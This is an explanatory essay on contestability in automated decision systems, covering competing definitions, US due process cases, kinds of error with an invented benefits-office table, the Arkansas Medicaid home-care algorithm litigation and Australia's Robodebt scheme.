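# Contestability in automated decision systems and how it is built in from adoption to monitoring

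## What contestability means and why it is treated as a requirement

Contestability is a person's ability to challenge a decision effectively and get it changed if it is wrong. The term is mostly used for automated decisions, which banks, employers, schools and welfare agencies make about people with the help of software. The software may be a simple points formula or a machine-learning model, which derives its rules from past cases. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists do not all mean the same thing by contestability.

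A bank's software scores a woman's loan application, the bank refuses her, and a letter tells her that her credit history is too short and her debt too high for her income. Stewart (2026), in *Beyond Explanation*, uses a similar case to show how little such a letter lets an applicant do. To dispute the refusal, she would have to check that the bank had her figures right, find out whether different figures would have changed the result, and compare her treatment with that of similar applicants, and the letter helps with none of this. Even with the evidence, she could still fail. The bank may have no appeals desk, its reviewers may follow no stated criteria, or it may admit the mistake but leave her record unchanged. Stewart treats each of these as a separate failure with its own solution, and argues that most research and regulation has addressed a different one, decisions given without reasons.

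### What counts as the decision

In this example, the applicant is the decision subject, the bank is the operator, and whoever built the scoring software is the developer. The automated decision system includes more than the software. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), a set of recommendations to the US government that grew out of a workshop of officials, technology companies and advocates, counts people, policy and data as parts of the system along with the technology. The refusal might be due to a stranger's debt in the applicant's file, a lending rule, or an employee who misread the screen, and a challenge limited to the software would miss all of these.

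Landau and colleagues apply their recommendations to systems that affect individuals, whether the software makes decisions or only supports them. Suppose the software gives a loan applicant a credit score of 580, and the rules let a loan officer approve only scores above 580. The officer formally refuses the loan, but Landau and colleagues argue that the algorithm effectively made the decision, because the rule left the officer nothing to decide.

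The 580 case is extreme. If the officer had real discretion to lend at 575, she would be making her own judgement, and the applicant could dispute both the score and how she interpreted it. Even without that discretion, the applicant could challenge a refusal based on an accurate score, because somebody chose 580 as the cutoff.

### Three definitions

Landau and colleagues define contestability as "the ability to effectively challenge a decision". An applicant who receives notice, reasons and an appeal form still cannot challenge a decision effectively if she cannot take time off work to pursue the appeal, or if nobody handling it can change the result. The definition therefore covers the money, language and legal help that people bring to a dispute. It also covers systemic challenges, which dispute how a system treats everyone and can begin before the system has decided a single case. Landau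 and colleagues do not specify how much contestability is enough, saying only that the level should suit the domain.

Alfrink and colleagues (2023) treat contestability as a property of the system. They consider an AI system contestable when it stays open and responsive to human intervention throughout its life, from design onwards. This definition covers much that a loan applicant would never see, such as developers arguing over which data to use, an outside auditor inspecting the system, or a bank employee correcting a score before the letter goes out.

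Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, quote that account but prefer a much narrower one. They define contestability as giving the decision subject information she can use to support a demand that the operator revoke the decision. A demand to "revoke" here includes a demand to review the decision, correct it or run the procedure again. They distinguish a triggering standard, which requires enough information to show a serious possibility of error and so start a review, from an overturn standard, which requires enough to reverse the decision. They adopt the triggering standard, so the applicant who finds a stranger's debt in her file has enough information, even if the reviewer then concludes that the debt made no difference.

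The narrow account is precise enough to test whether any given piece of information satisfies it. Huang and Grote object, with some justification, that the wide account combines goals that need different safeguards. But they assume a fully automated decision, which excludes cases where an officer has a real say, and they treat the legal process for appeals as a background condition. A bank could therefore satisfy their definition by sending an applicant an excellent letter, even if it had nobody to read the reply. Under the definition by Landau and colleagues, that would be a failure. Their definition is closest to what the applicant wants, which is to have a wrong refusal corrected.

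### Explanation, recourse, justification and oversight

Several neighbouring ideas sound like contestability, and a bank could supply any of them while leaving the applicant unable to challenge anything.

The letter with its reasons is a one-way explanation from the bank, which chooses what to include. If the bank told her that her score was 0.73 and the threshold 0.80, she would understand the refusal better but still could not check the 0.73. Landau and colleagues agree that contestability requires meaningful explanations, but also more than that. Stewart tried to measure the difference by collecting 168 legal cases about algorithmic decisions. Challengers succeeded in one of the 11 concluded cases in which they got no evidence about the system, and in 101 of the 109 in which they got some. Stewart says that the gap almost certainly reflects which cases reach court and does not show that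 access to evidence causes success. The coding also weakens the evidence, because one researcher did all of it and counted borderline cases as having partial access if the plaintiffs could state specific, testable claims about the system, which is already a good part of a winning case.

Recourse is advice on what to change to get a better decision next time. The bank might tell the applicant that it would have lent to her if she had owed $4,000 less. This is a counterfactual explanation, which names a changed input that would have produced a different result. It is useful advice if the bank's figures are right, but if the debt belongs to someone else, following it would mean repaying money she never borrowed. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) says that someone seeking recourse takes the decision as correct, while someone contesting it takes it as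 incorrect. Huang and Grote add that the two call for different facts. Advice has to concern things she can change, such as her debts, while grounds for a challenge often concern things she can't, such as her race. "You would have got the loan if you were white" is worthless as advice but very strong as a complaint. They also point out that recourse presumes cooperation, while a challenge is adversarial, so a bank that chooses the counterfactuals has some reason to leave out the embarrassing ones. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, likewise treat contestability as the broader idea, because it requires a route for the complaint and a process for reviewing it as well as information.

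Whether the bank should use this software at all is a question of justification, in Huang and Grote's terms. It concerns all applicants and depends on the model's overall track record and fairness, and the developer and operator bear the burden of proof. In an individual challenge, the applicant bears that burden and has to find the error in her own case. The model may be wrong about her despite an excellent record, and it may have assessed her application correctly even if it treats a group unjustly. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Designing for Contestation*, draw a similar distinction when they warn that reviewing decisions one at a time may never expose a bias that runs through all of them, and they suggest third-party audits to find it. Systemic challenges are hard to place in this division because they are challenges to the system's justification.

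Human oversight, finally, means that the bank's own staff watch the software and correct it. Good oversight might fix a mistake in the applicant's case without her knowing, but it gives her no way to start that process herself. The officer bound by the 580 rule is a human in the loop who can do nothing for her. In the same workshop paper, Lyons and colleagues distinguish designing for contestability, which lets expert users question and correct a model, from designing for contestation, which gives decision subjects a way to appeal. Most other writers use "contestability" for both, which causes a fair amount of confusion.

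### Where the duty comes from

In the United States, the duty to let people challenge official decisions predates automated decision systems. It rests on due process, the constitutional guarantee that government will not take away life, liberty or property without a fair procedure. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) concerned New York City residents whose welfare payments officials had stopped or were about to stop. The city already sent recipients a letter with reasons, gave them seven days to request a review by a higher official, and accepted written statements. A full hearing was available after the payments ended. The Court accepted the notice but objected that recipients could not appear and speak before the official who made the final decision, or question the witnesses against them. It held that they must have this chance before the payments stopped, because a person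 cut off by mistake might have nothing to live on while waiting for a hearing.

The Court also required an impartial decision maker who had taken no part in the determination under review. This person had to decide only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing, and to state the reasons for the decision and the evidence relied on. The procedure also had to fit the "capacities and circumstances" of the people using it, and the Court noted that many recipients lacked the education to argue their case in writing. Justice Black dissented, partly because the government would have to keep paying people it believed ineligible until it had held a hearing.

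Six years later Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, limited the reach of that ruling. George Eldridge had lost his disability benefits after a state agency, working from a questionnaire and medical reports, concluded that he was no longer disabled. The opinion weighs three factors:

1. the private interest at stake;
2. the risk of error under the existing procedure, together with the probable value of additional safeguards;
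3. the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

On this balance, Eldridge was not entitled to a hearing before his benefits stopped. Disability benefits do not depend on financial need, and the decision is based mostly on medical documents. He could also see his file, answer in writing, and get a full hearing and back payments afterwards. Justice Brennan's dissent pointed out that Eldridge's family had meanwhile lost their house and furniture and were sleeping in one bed.

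The US Constitution requires notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to meet it, but it does not prescribe a fixed set of procedures. How much process someone gets depends on a balance of factors. Automation bears most directly on the factor that covers the risk of error and the value of an extra check, because software can change both. Due process still applies when a public body uses such tools. The Houston school district used a statistical method for estimating pupils' academic growth to evaluate teachers and, in a number of cases, to end their contracts. The company that designed the method treated its code and methodology as trade secrets. Lyons and colleagues recount that twelve teachers and their union argued successfully in court that this violated due process, because the teachers lacked the information to challenge their terminations meaningfully.

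None of this directly binds private companies such as banks, so their duty has to come from statute. Stewart gives three reasons for imposing it: credit and anti-discrimination law already contains similar duties, people have few alternatives to the organisations that provide loans, jobs and housing, and companies benefit when someone finds the faults in their systems.

### Building it in from the start

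The idea that designers should plan for challenges, rather than leave them to an appeals office, took shape in the late 2010s. Hirsch and colleagues proposed contestability as a design principle in 2017, while developing software that evaluates how psychotherapists conduct therapy. Lyons and colleagues observe that the user in this case is unusual, because the therapist is both an expert and the person being evaluated. Hirsch and colleagues worried that employers might use the scores as a blunt assessment tool, and wanted therapists to be able to correct errors and record their disagreement. They suggested testing the model to improve its accuracy, giving users explanations and confidence scores they can trace back, training users, and continuing to monitor for faults in the system as a whole.

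*Human intervention in automated decision-making* (Almada, 2019) extended the idea to data protection law and to people without special expertise. European law already gave people a right to human intervention in certain automated decisions. Almada argued that this right was not enough on its own, because people might lack the information to use it and the human who intervenes might also be biased. He proposed contestability by design, which treats the means of contesting a decision as a requirement at every stage of a system's life.

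Landau and colleagues start even earlier, with the choice whether to automate at all, and they insist that no single feature or practice will be enough. They argue that a system's design can make a legal right unusable even if the right remains in law. If the bank picks a model with so many variables that no one can explain how it reached 580, the applicant still has the right to dispute the score but can't exercise it.

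### Reasons for it, and an objection

The simplest reason for contestability is that decisions are sometimes wrong and the person affected often knows something the operator does not. This reason is stronger when errors are common and can be corrected. A second reason does not depend on the error rate. Lyons and colleagues cite work arguing that the ability to contest important decisions upholds dignity and autonomy, and Huang and Grote connect it with agency, a person's capacity to act on her own behalf. On this view, a person deserves a hearing even if the decision turns out to be right. A third reason is legitimacy. An institution that exercises power over people should be able to justify its decisions on grounds they could accept, and a challenge is an opportunity to make it do so. Operators can also learn from challenges, since a series of similar complaints may point to a fault that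 no single case would reveal, but only if someone reads the complaints together.

The main philosophical objection is that these requirements hold machines to a standard that nobody applies to officials. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that people overestimate how transparent human decision makers are. A loan officer who decides on a hunch will afterwards give reasons that may have had little influence on her decision. If we accept that from the officer, the argument goes, we should accept it from software that is no more opaque. Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, add that the cases in which only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision are too rare and scattered to support a right to an explanation.

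In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill grants that software may be as transparent as people but denies that this is enough. He argues that human opacity is stable and much the same from person to person, so its results, including prejudice, are fairly predictable. The opacity of AI systems, he says, varies with their data, goals and methods, and may produce new forms of discrimination and new ways of hiding them. Part of his case rests on fears that AI could destroy humanity, which have little relevance to loan decisions. His argument about discrimination is relevant, but he asserts that human prejudice is predictable more than he demonstrates it.

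Stewart's reasons for treating algorithms differently are more practical. One faulty rule affects thousands of applications. A lawyer can cross-examine an official but not a model. However, a model allows a test that is rarely possible with a person, which is to change one figure, run the application again, and see whether the answer changes.

The objection is also much weaker against contestability than against transparency. It works best against demands to reveal a model's inner workings, because officials don't have to reveal as much about their own minds. But in *Goldberg*, the U.S. Supreme Court required human welfare officials to provide notice, reasons, a chance to answer and an impartial reviewer, decades before machine learning became a concern. When Lyons and colleagues analysed 65 submissions on a proposed set of Australian AI ethics principles, they found no agreement on the exact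 nature of contestability, but the submissions treated it as requiring the same processes as challenges to human decisions. New York City made a version of the point about rarity when it defended its procedures in *Goldberg*. It argued that most recipients accepted the loss of their benefits without a challenge, so the city and state could save time and money by holding hearings only afterwards. The Court still required a hearing before benefits were cut off.

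## Kinds of error and why no single feature answers them all

A person who challenges a decision has to show what was wrong with it, and how she can do that depends on the source of the error. *Recommendations for Government Development and Use of Advanced Automated Systems* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024), which opens *Challenging the Machine*, lists five sources. Developers may train a model on unsuitable data, or write software that misstates the law. The data about the person may be wrong or irrelevant. An official may misread the software's output. And a probabilistic tool, which estimates what is likely, gets some cases wrong even when everyone has done their work properly.

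Landau and colleagues acknowledge that there may be other sources. They take their definition of "wrong" from US administrative law, under which a court can set aside a decision that is, for example, arbitrary, contrary to statute or unsupported by the evidence. By this definition, it is not an error to deny a benefit to a family that earns more than the legal limit, however much the family needs the money.

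### Who can see the error and prove it

The applicant is usually the best judge of whether the facts on file are hers. If her file contains a stranger's debt, she can show that it isn't hers with a letter from the lender, and the office can correct the record and decide again. This corrects only her case, unless the same faulty source has supplied data about other people too. Huang and Grote give the example of Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because its records show too much debt for her income. If the records are out of date, they argue, the bank should simply check them with her and rerun the application. That is easier and more reliable than hoping an explanation will mention the faulty figure. They add that the bank may also have used the wrong formula for the ratio of debt to income, an error that checking the records with Aisha would not reveal.

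One kind of error is a miscoded rule, where the software applies the wrong formula. Every figure in the file can be right and the software can run as its programmers wrote it, so the applicant and the technical staff have little reason to suspect anything. Someone who knows the rule, such as a welfare lawyer or an experienced caseworker, is most likely to notice. She can prove the error by comparing the code with the statute, or by entering a test case to which she already knows the right answer. Because the same code runs on every application, the office must reopen old cases as well as fix the rule. The legal scholar Danielle Keats Citron describes how programmers in the mid-2000s put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system. As a result, the state denied some pregnant women Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes. Australia's Robodebt scheme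 also got the law wrong when it calculated welfare debts by averaging people's annual income.

Landau and colleagues warn of a less obvious version of this error. For example, if the law grants a treatment on grounds of "medical necessity", the software may use a list of sensible factors but omit the one that makes the treatment necessary for a particular patient. They argue that she must be able to raise that factor with a reviewer, because the legal standard is medical necessity and the list is only an attempt to capture it.

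Unsuitable training data is harder to see because no single case file shows it. Suppose a developer trains a model on past cases that include very few self-employed people, and the model treats irregular income as a bad sign. A self-employed applicant sees only a refusal that seems odd. To prove the error, she would need to compare many applicants or find out what data the developer used, and normally only the developer, the operator or an auditor can do that. In Idaho, a new formula introduced around 2011 cut some disabled people's care budgets by as much as 42 percent. After the local branch of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) sued, it emerged that the state had thrown away most of its deeply flawed data and built the formula on what was left. Correcting an error like this also affects everyone, and it is more disruptive than fixing a line of code because a new model may change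 decisions that nobody disputed.

When an official misreads the software's output, the evidence is inside the office. Suppose the software marks an application "refer", meaning that it needs another document, and an officer reads this as a refusal. The applicant gets an ordinary refusal letter. A colleague could quickly spot the mistake by comparing the screen with the decision, provided somebody kept a copy of the screen. Correcting the decision helps only that applicant, so if several officers make the same mistake, the office should change the label.

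A probabilistic tool will make some errors regardless, and there may be nothing to repair. If a model is right 95% of the time, a person contesting its prediction has to show that he is among the other 5%. Huang and Grote imagine a hospital model that predicts a high risk of chronic fatigue for Yaojun, who is vegan. Vegan diets tend to contain less iron, and a lack of iron often leads to fatigue, so the prediction is reasonable for most vegans. But Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder in which patients tend to have too much iron. His diagnosis is good evidence that the model is wrong about him, but not about anyone without the condition. He would need a fair amount of medical knowledge to make this argument, or a doctor to make it for him.

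An auditor can estimate how often such errors occur, and Landau and colleagues want designers and users to know the rate. No individual appeal can settle whether that rate is tolerable, because the question concerns everyone the system affects. The sources of error also overlap in practice. For example, one could equally blame Yaojun's result on training data with too few thalassemia patients.

### An office with 1,500 wrong refusals

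An invented example shows why the mix of errors matters. A benefits office that uses a machine-learning model and coded rules refuses 10,000 applications a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. Wrong personal data accounts for 500 of these, a miscoded rule for 300, unsuitable training data for 250, and misreading by staff for 200. The last 250 are residual errors, which the model makes even when everyone has done their work properly. For simplicity, the example gives each wrong refusal a single cause, though in practice causes can overlap.

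The office can afford one safeguard. It could send explanations that list the main factors behind the software's result, or give applicants the right to see and correct their data. It could hire a human reviewer with the power to reverse refusals. It could switch to an interpretable model, simple enough for a person to follow, or pay outside auditors to test the system on many cases. In the table, "yes" means that the safeguard alone would reveal most errors of that kind, "partly" means that it would reveal some, given luck or expert help, and "no" means that it would reveal few or none. The table makes the generous assumption that every refused applicant uses whatever the safeguard offers her.

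| Source of error | Wrong refusals | Explanation | Data-correction right | Human reviewer | Interpretable model | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong personal data | 500 | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Miscoded rule | 300 | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Unsuitable training data | 250 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Misread output | 200 | Partly | No | Yes | No | Partly |
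| Residual error | 250 | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly |
| Errors marked "yes" | 1,500 in all | 0 | 500 | 200 | 300 | 550 |

The table sets out an argument using made-up numbers, and its entries are judgements that a reader could dispute. For instance, an explanation might deserve a "yes" for wrong personal data if the letter listed every figure the software used.

On these judgements, the audit reliably reveals the most errors, 550 of the 1,500. But finding the miscoded rule doesn't get anyone their benefit until the office works out which 300 of its 10,000 refusals depended on that rule and reverses them. The data-correction right reveals 500 errors but doesn't help the other 1,000 people, whose records may be accurate. All five safeguards together are rated "yes" for only 1,250 errors. The remaining 250 people have to bring a fact that the model did not use to a reviewer who is willing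 to consider it.

Human review is the obvious candidate for a single feature that answers every kind of error, because it has at least a "partly" in every row. A thorough reviewer might turn them all into "yes", but she would have to check the facts with the applicant, compare the software with the statute and know how the model treats similar people, which amounts to several safeguards rather than one. She also sees only the cases that people bring to her. If one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants in each group asks for a review, 150 cases reach her and 1,350 do not. Those 1,350 include 270 of the 300 people refused under the miscoded rule, which will produce another 300 wrong refusals next year.

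This argument assumes that the errors are spread across several kinds. If 1,400 of the 1,500 came from wrong personal data, the right to correct that data would be enough to address nearly all of them. But an office would know its mix of errors that well only if it had already found most of them.

### The Arkansas home-care algorithm

Arkansas's Medicaid home-care programme allows a rough test of the table. It pays for care at home so that disabled and elderly people can stay out of nursing homes. Until the end of 2015, nurses used their professional judgement to set each person's hours of care. In January 2016 the state replaced that judgement with an algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups. According to the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, the federal Medicaid agency had approved it on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool.

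Nurses still asked more than 280 questions, but the software now sorted each person into one of 23 groups with a fixed number of hours of care. Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a handout by the lawyers who sued the state, reports that by the department's own count in May 2016, 47% of beneficiaries, about 4,000 people, had lost hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy and uses a wheelchair, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved. Officials defended the change as more objective than the nurses' decisions and said that many people had gained hours.

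The first coding problem came out at a federal trial in October 2016. Kevin De Liban of Legal Aid asked the algorithm's designer, Brant Fries, to use an assessment report to work out which group Ethel Jacobs, one of the plaintiffs, belonged in. His result differed from the software's. After a break, the state's lawyer admitted a mistake and said the state would restore Jacobs's hours. The company that supplied the software had used a version of the algorithm that did not account for diabetes, and Fries later reported to the state that this had hurt about 19% of beneficiaries. He did not consider the omission an error, and New York used the same version. A separate fault in the coding of cerebral palsy produced wrong results for hundreds of people, mostly too few hours, and the software company's president accepted that it was his company's mistake.

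Most of this fits the table. People could not have found the diabetes problem by checking their own records, because the records could be accurate. At one point before the federal ruling, only nine of the 196 people who had appealed individually had won, most of them Legal Aid clients who argued on procedural grounds. The problem came to light when an outside expert recalculated a result, much as an auditor would, although De Liban had only wanted to know why Jacobs's hours had fallen.

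But the table overstates how much interpretable models help, because a miscoded rule in a readable model is found only if somebody who knows the rule reads the model. The Arkansas algorithm was a sort of 16-page flowchart that a patient person could follow with expert help. Yet according to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the official in charge and his senior staff testified that they could not explain it and knew of nobody in the department who could.

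The table also omits a cause of the cuts that was a policy choice rather than a coding error. The algorithm determined how much care one group needed relative to another, but the state chose the number of hours for each group. Legal Aid says the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind those numbers. Software without errors would probably still have cut many people's hours, and their complaint would have been about the policy.

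### What the courts decided

The courts mostly left the algorithm in place. In July 2016 the federal court ordered the state not to reduce Jacobs's benefits until it had decided her case, but refused to suspend the assessment tool or the programme, according to the docket in Justia's *Ledgerwood et al v. Gillespie* (2016). After the trial, Judge Marshall (2016), in *Jacobs v. Gillespie*, ruled for Jacobs on notice but against her claim that the state had no ascertainable standards for its decisions. The state could therefore keep the algorithm if its letters explained in plain terms why it was reducing someone's benefits, with specific references to the method where applicable. The court later awarded Legal Aid $83,787.30 for its costs and 378.9 hours of work, which suggests that a beneficiary was unlikely to find the problem alone.

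Seven beneficiaries then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the algorithm. According to Justia's summary of an early appeal, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood (Majority)*, they alleged that the change had reduced their hours by 43% on average. In May 2018 the trial court found that the department's public notice had not described the nature and significance of the change. The court barred the department from using the algorithm for anyone until it had properly adopted the rule.

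Within days the department adopted the same method again as an emergency rule, which required no public comment. The trial judge called the emergency manufactured and held the department in contempt. The Arkansas Supreme Court reversed the contempt finding because the judge's order had demanded only a properly adopted rule, and the emergency procedure was a proper way to adopt one. Chief Justice Kemp (2019), dissenting in *Ark. Dep't of Human Servs. v. Ledgerwood*, agreed with the trial judge that the department had deliberately disobeyed the order. By then the department had adopted a final rule and the trial court had lifted its ban, so in *Dept. of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2019) the Supreme Court dismissed the appeal against the ban as moot.

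The beneficiaries won two challenges over notice, one about the letters to individuals and one about the announcement to the public. Neither challenge settled whether the algorithm measured people's needs correctly.

### Why software and policy need each other

Landau and colleagues say that some techniques for contestability are part of the technology and others are part of the policy of the whole system. The Arkansas case suggests that either kind achieves very little without the other.

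Programmers could correct the cerebral palsy fault, but that did not help people who had already lost care. In internal emails, officials suggested that those who had not appealed had given up their legal right to object, even though the department itself had not known about the fault. One of them later argued for compensation. To pay these people back, somebody needed the authority to reopen cases that nobody had contested.

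The department still needed competent administration after it introduced a new assessment tool in January 2019. Under Medicaid rules, a beneficiary who appeals in time keeps her care until after the hearing. In *Elder v. Gillespie*, Chief Judge Smith (2022) describes three people whose care the department reduced or stopped despite their requests to continue it. They went without services for two or three months, and the department conceded that this was a mistake. They alleged that it had programmed its computers to make cuts no later than the tenth day after notice, and that staff failed to check whether appeals had arrived on time. Smith let the case proceed without deciding whether these allegations were true. If they were, a more accurate algorithm would not have protected the three during an appeal, because they needed someone to read their letters before the deadline and stop the cut.

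Policies also depend on the software. Marshall's order required letters that explained each cut by reference to the method, and the department could write them only if a person or program could trace the cut through the algorithm. The department later gave people lists of the assessment items that had changed from one year to the next, which required keeping the old answers. In Idaho, people could appeal their budgets, but the ACLU's lawyer said the officials who heard the appeals thought they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question the formula. Giving them more authority would not have solved the problem of expertise.

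Arkansas also could not go back to having nurses set hours at their discretion. A federal Medicaid official told the state that the agency had approved no alternative to the algorithm and would not approve one that relied on professional discretion, the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette reported. Switching off the software would have left the department with no approved way to set anyone's hours.

The lawsuit over the interrupted care settled for almost $500,000, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the plaintiffs' side. The state also agreed to fix its appeals process, give people better notice of the reasons for cuts and track key statistics. In the earlier litigation, the department had told a court that it did not regularly count the people whose hours the algorithm reduced.

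## Deciding whether to automate and what to buy

Arkansas had already determined much of what an appeal could achieve before anyone appealed a cut in care hours. It had adopted a method that its senior staff could not explain, used software that left out diabetes, and kept no approved alternative. Agencies make choices like these before the system decides any cases, and reversing them later is slow and expensive. For instance, if the contract gives an agency no right to see how the software works, its appeals officers will be able to explain little about how a decision was reached.

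Landau and colleagues start with the choice of whether to automate at all, and suggest an early risk assessment as one time to raise contestability. They say that some machine-learning techniques may be incompatible with contestability in a given context, and that agencies should not use those techniques there.

An agency first has to work out what the law requires it to decide, whether software can decide that from the available data, and what happens to people when the software is wrong. Comparing techniques and planning how to stop using the chosen one only make sense after that. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong at almost every step.

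### The legal test and the missing data

Robodebt began with pilots in 2015 and ran for about four years. It was meant to recover money from people who had under-reported their wages while receiving social security payments. The Department of Human Services, which made the payments, compared the income people had reported with the income their employers had reported to the tax office.

Under the Social Security Act, a person's entitlement depends on what she actually earned in each fortnight. The tax office had only a total for the year or for the period the employer had named. The calculation required up to 26 fortnightly figures, so the software divided the total evenly across the fortnights. According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved in the scheme, the department then subtracted the reported income from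 the averaged income, invited the recipient to explain the difference, and demanded repayment if she could not.

Suppose a woman earns $1,000 a fortnight for the first half of the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit in the second half, correctly reporting no income:

- Her income for the year is 13 × $1,000 = $13,000.
- The average is $13,000 ÷ 26 = $500 a fortnight.
- The software treats her as having earned, and hidden, $500 in each of the 13 fortnights in which she earned nothing.

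The size of the debt depends on the benefit's rules. If a hypothetical benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $150 a fortnight, the software calculates that the department overpaid her by $175 each time, or $2,275 in all. The scheme's 10% penalty brings the bill to $2,502.50, although she owes nothing.

A man might instead earn $500 every fortnight of the year, claim the same benefit in the second half, and report no income. His annual total is also $13,000, but he really was overpaid $2,275. No software can distinguish these two people using only the annual total, because it does not show when they earned the money. To tell them apart, the department needed payslips or bank records.

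Averaging gives the right answer for someone with steady pay, but almost no recipient with earnings had a completely stable income, according to Professor Whiteford's analysis for the Royal Commission into the scheme, reported in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. The department had its own evidence before the scheme started. *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (Attorney-General's Department, 2023) mentions a 2014 analysis in which just over 95% of averaged debts differed from those staff had calculated by hand. That figure doesn't show how large the differences were, but it should have stopped anyone from treating an average as proof.

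### What happened to the legal advice

In June 2014, staff at Human Services wrote that legislation was no barrier, citing a section of the Act that permits averaging only in specific circumstances. Later that year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, advised that averaged debts might not be consistent with the law. A briefing to ministers in February 2015 still said the plan would need new legislation.

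On 25 March 2015, a Cabinet committee approved a proposal that did not mention averaging and stated that the way of assessing income would not change. The Royal Commission's overview, which the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) quotes, calls that statement false. It adds that a law to permit averaging would have had to change people's entitlements retrospectively and would certainly have met opposition in parliament.

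The government had therefore asked the right legal question and received a good answer, but officials left that answer out of the document that ministers relied on. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that every new budget proposal state whether it needs a change in the law to be lawful, and that any legal advice on that point be attached. The National Anti-Corruption Commission reports that the government has since implemented the recommendations on the budget process. It also found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, one by misleading the Department of Social Services while it prepared the 2015 submission and the other by misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

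Outside lawyers concluded in draft advice in 2018 that the law did not permit averaging income, but the government never had it finalised. The government stopped raising debts based solely on averaged income in November 2019, after the Solicitor-General gave similar advice.

### What an error does to people

Before Robodebt, a mismatch in the data was a reason to investigate. Staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year, choosing those most likely to involve overpayments. They checked the file, contacted the recipient and, if necessary, asked employers for details. Under Robodebt, the department presumed a debt unless the recipient disproved it. This sometimes involved wages earned five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters so that people would have to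 respond online.

An impact assessment should identify who would be harmed by an error, what they would need to correct it, and how likely they are to have it. Human Services could have estimated that likelihood from its 2015 pilots, in which only about 40% of people responded. By late 2016 it was sending 20,000 letters a week. At the pilots' response rate, about 12,000 of the people it wrote to each week would not reply, and the system would average their income as a result.

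By 27 January 2017 the department had raised averaged debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had been through the online system. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts totalling $1.751 billion. It had expected the budget package that contained the scheme to save $1.7 billion over five years.

People could appeal throughout, and some won. Several tribunal members ruled that an average could not prove a debt. According to the overview in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*, the department corrected those cases but otherwise ignored the rulings, which was easier because the tribunal did not publish them.

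The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that officials record which vulnerable people a compliance programme might affect and how staff will deal with them, and that they consult advocacy groups beforehand. Officials should also document the assumptions behind promised savings. Robodebt's planners seem to have assumed that hundreds of thousands of mismatches were unpaid debts, although manual reviews had probably already recovered most of the money. Some laws now require an impact assessment, but one completed after the savings are in the budget is unlikely to change much.

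### Comparing techniques

*A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) divides systems into five types: hand-coded, glass-box, black-box, general-purpose and agentic. People write the rules of a hand-coded system, while glass-box and black-box models learn theirs from data. Users can follow how a glass-box model reaches its result, but not how a black-box model does. General-purpose systems include large language models, and agentic systems can carry out a series of actions on their own. The typology separates systems only where the technical difference matters for public values, for example by changing whether a citizen can contest a decision.

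A readable technique does not guarantee a lawful system. Robodebt was unlawful even though it was hand-coded, the easiest type to read. Rystrøm and colleagues add that thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to follow, and that a plain rule can still discriminate. Their example is a rule that refuses benefits after six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women on maternity leave.

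For models that learn from data, the main dispute is whether to use a black box at all. It goes back to *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* (2019), in which the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that high-stakes decisions call for interpretable models. A separate program can explain a black box's output afterwards, but the explanation is an approximation and may not match what the model did. With an interpretable model, a person can read the calculation directly. Interpretable models are not always as accurate, which makes the choice harder, but according to the survey *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), simple yet accurate models exist for many real datasets.

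Recent evidence suggests that the loss in accuracy from choosing an interpretable model is often small, though not always zero. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking. If the models were scoring borrowers, and each was given 1,000 random pairs of one who will repay and one who will not, the black box would rank about 917 pairs correctly and the interpretable model about 900.

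The same paper is the best recent evidence against Rudin's advice. It tests explanations by building a new predictor from them, and on its datasets this predictor performs nearly as well as the black box. An agency could then keep the black box's accuracy and still understand most of how it reaches decisions. However, the paper also describes a programming error during development that reversed every explanation from one popular method. The researchers caught it, but a benefits office might miss such an error and send applicants letters that give the opposite of the real reasons.

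*When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) tests a mixed approach on kidneys from deceased donors. Interpretable rules resolved 93.5% of cases, and the average cost of the decisions was 9.1% higher than with XGBoost, a widely used black-box method. The increase was essentially zero where the system was most certain and came mostly from less certain cases. An agency could similarly use interpretable rules to settle the clear cases and send the rest to staff.

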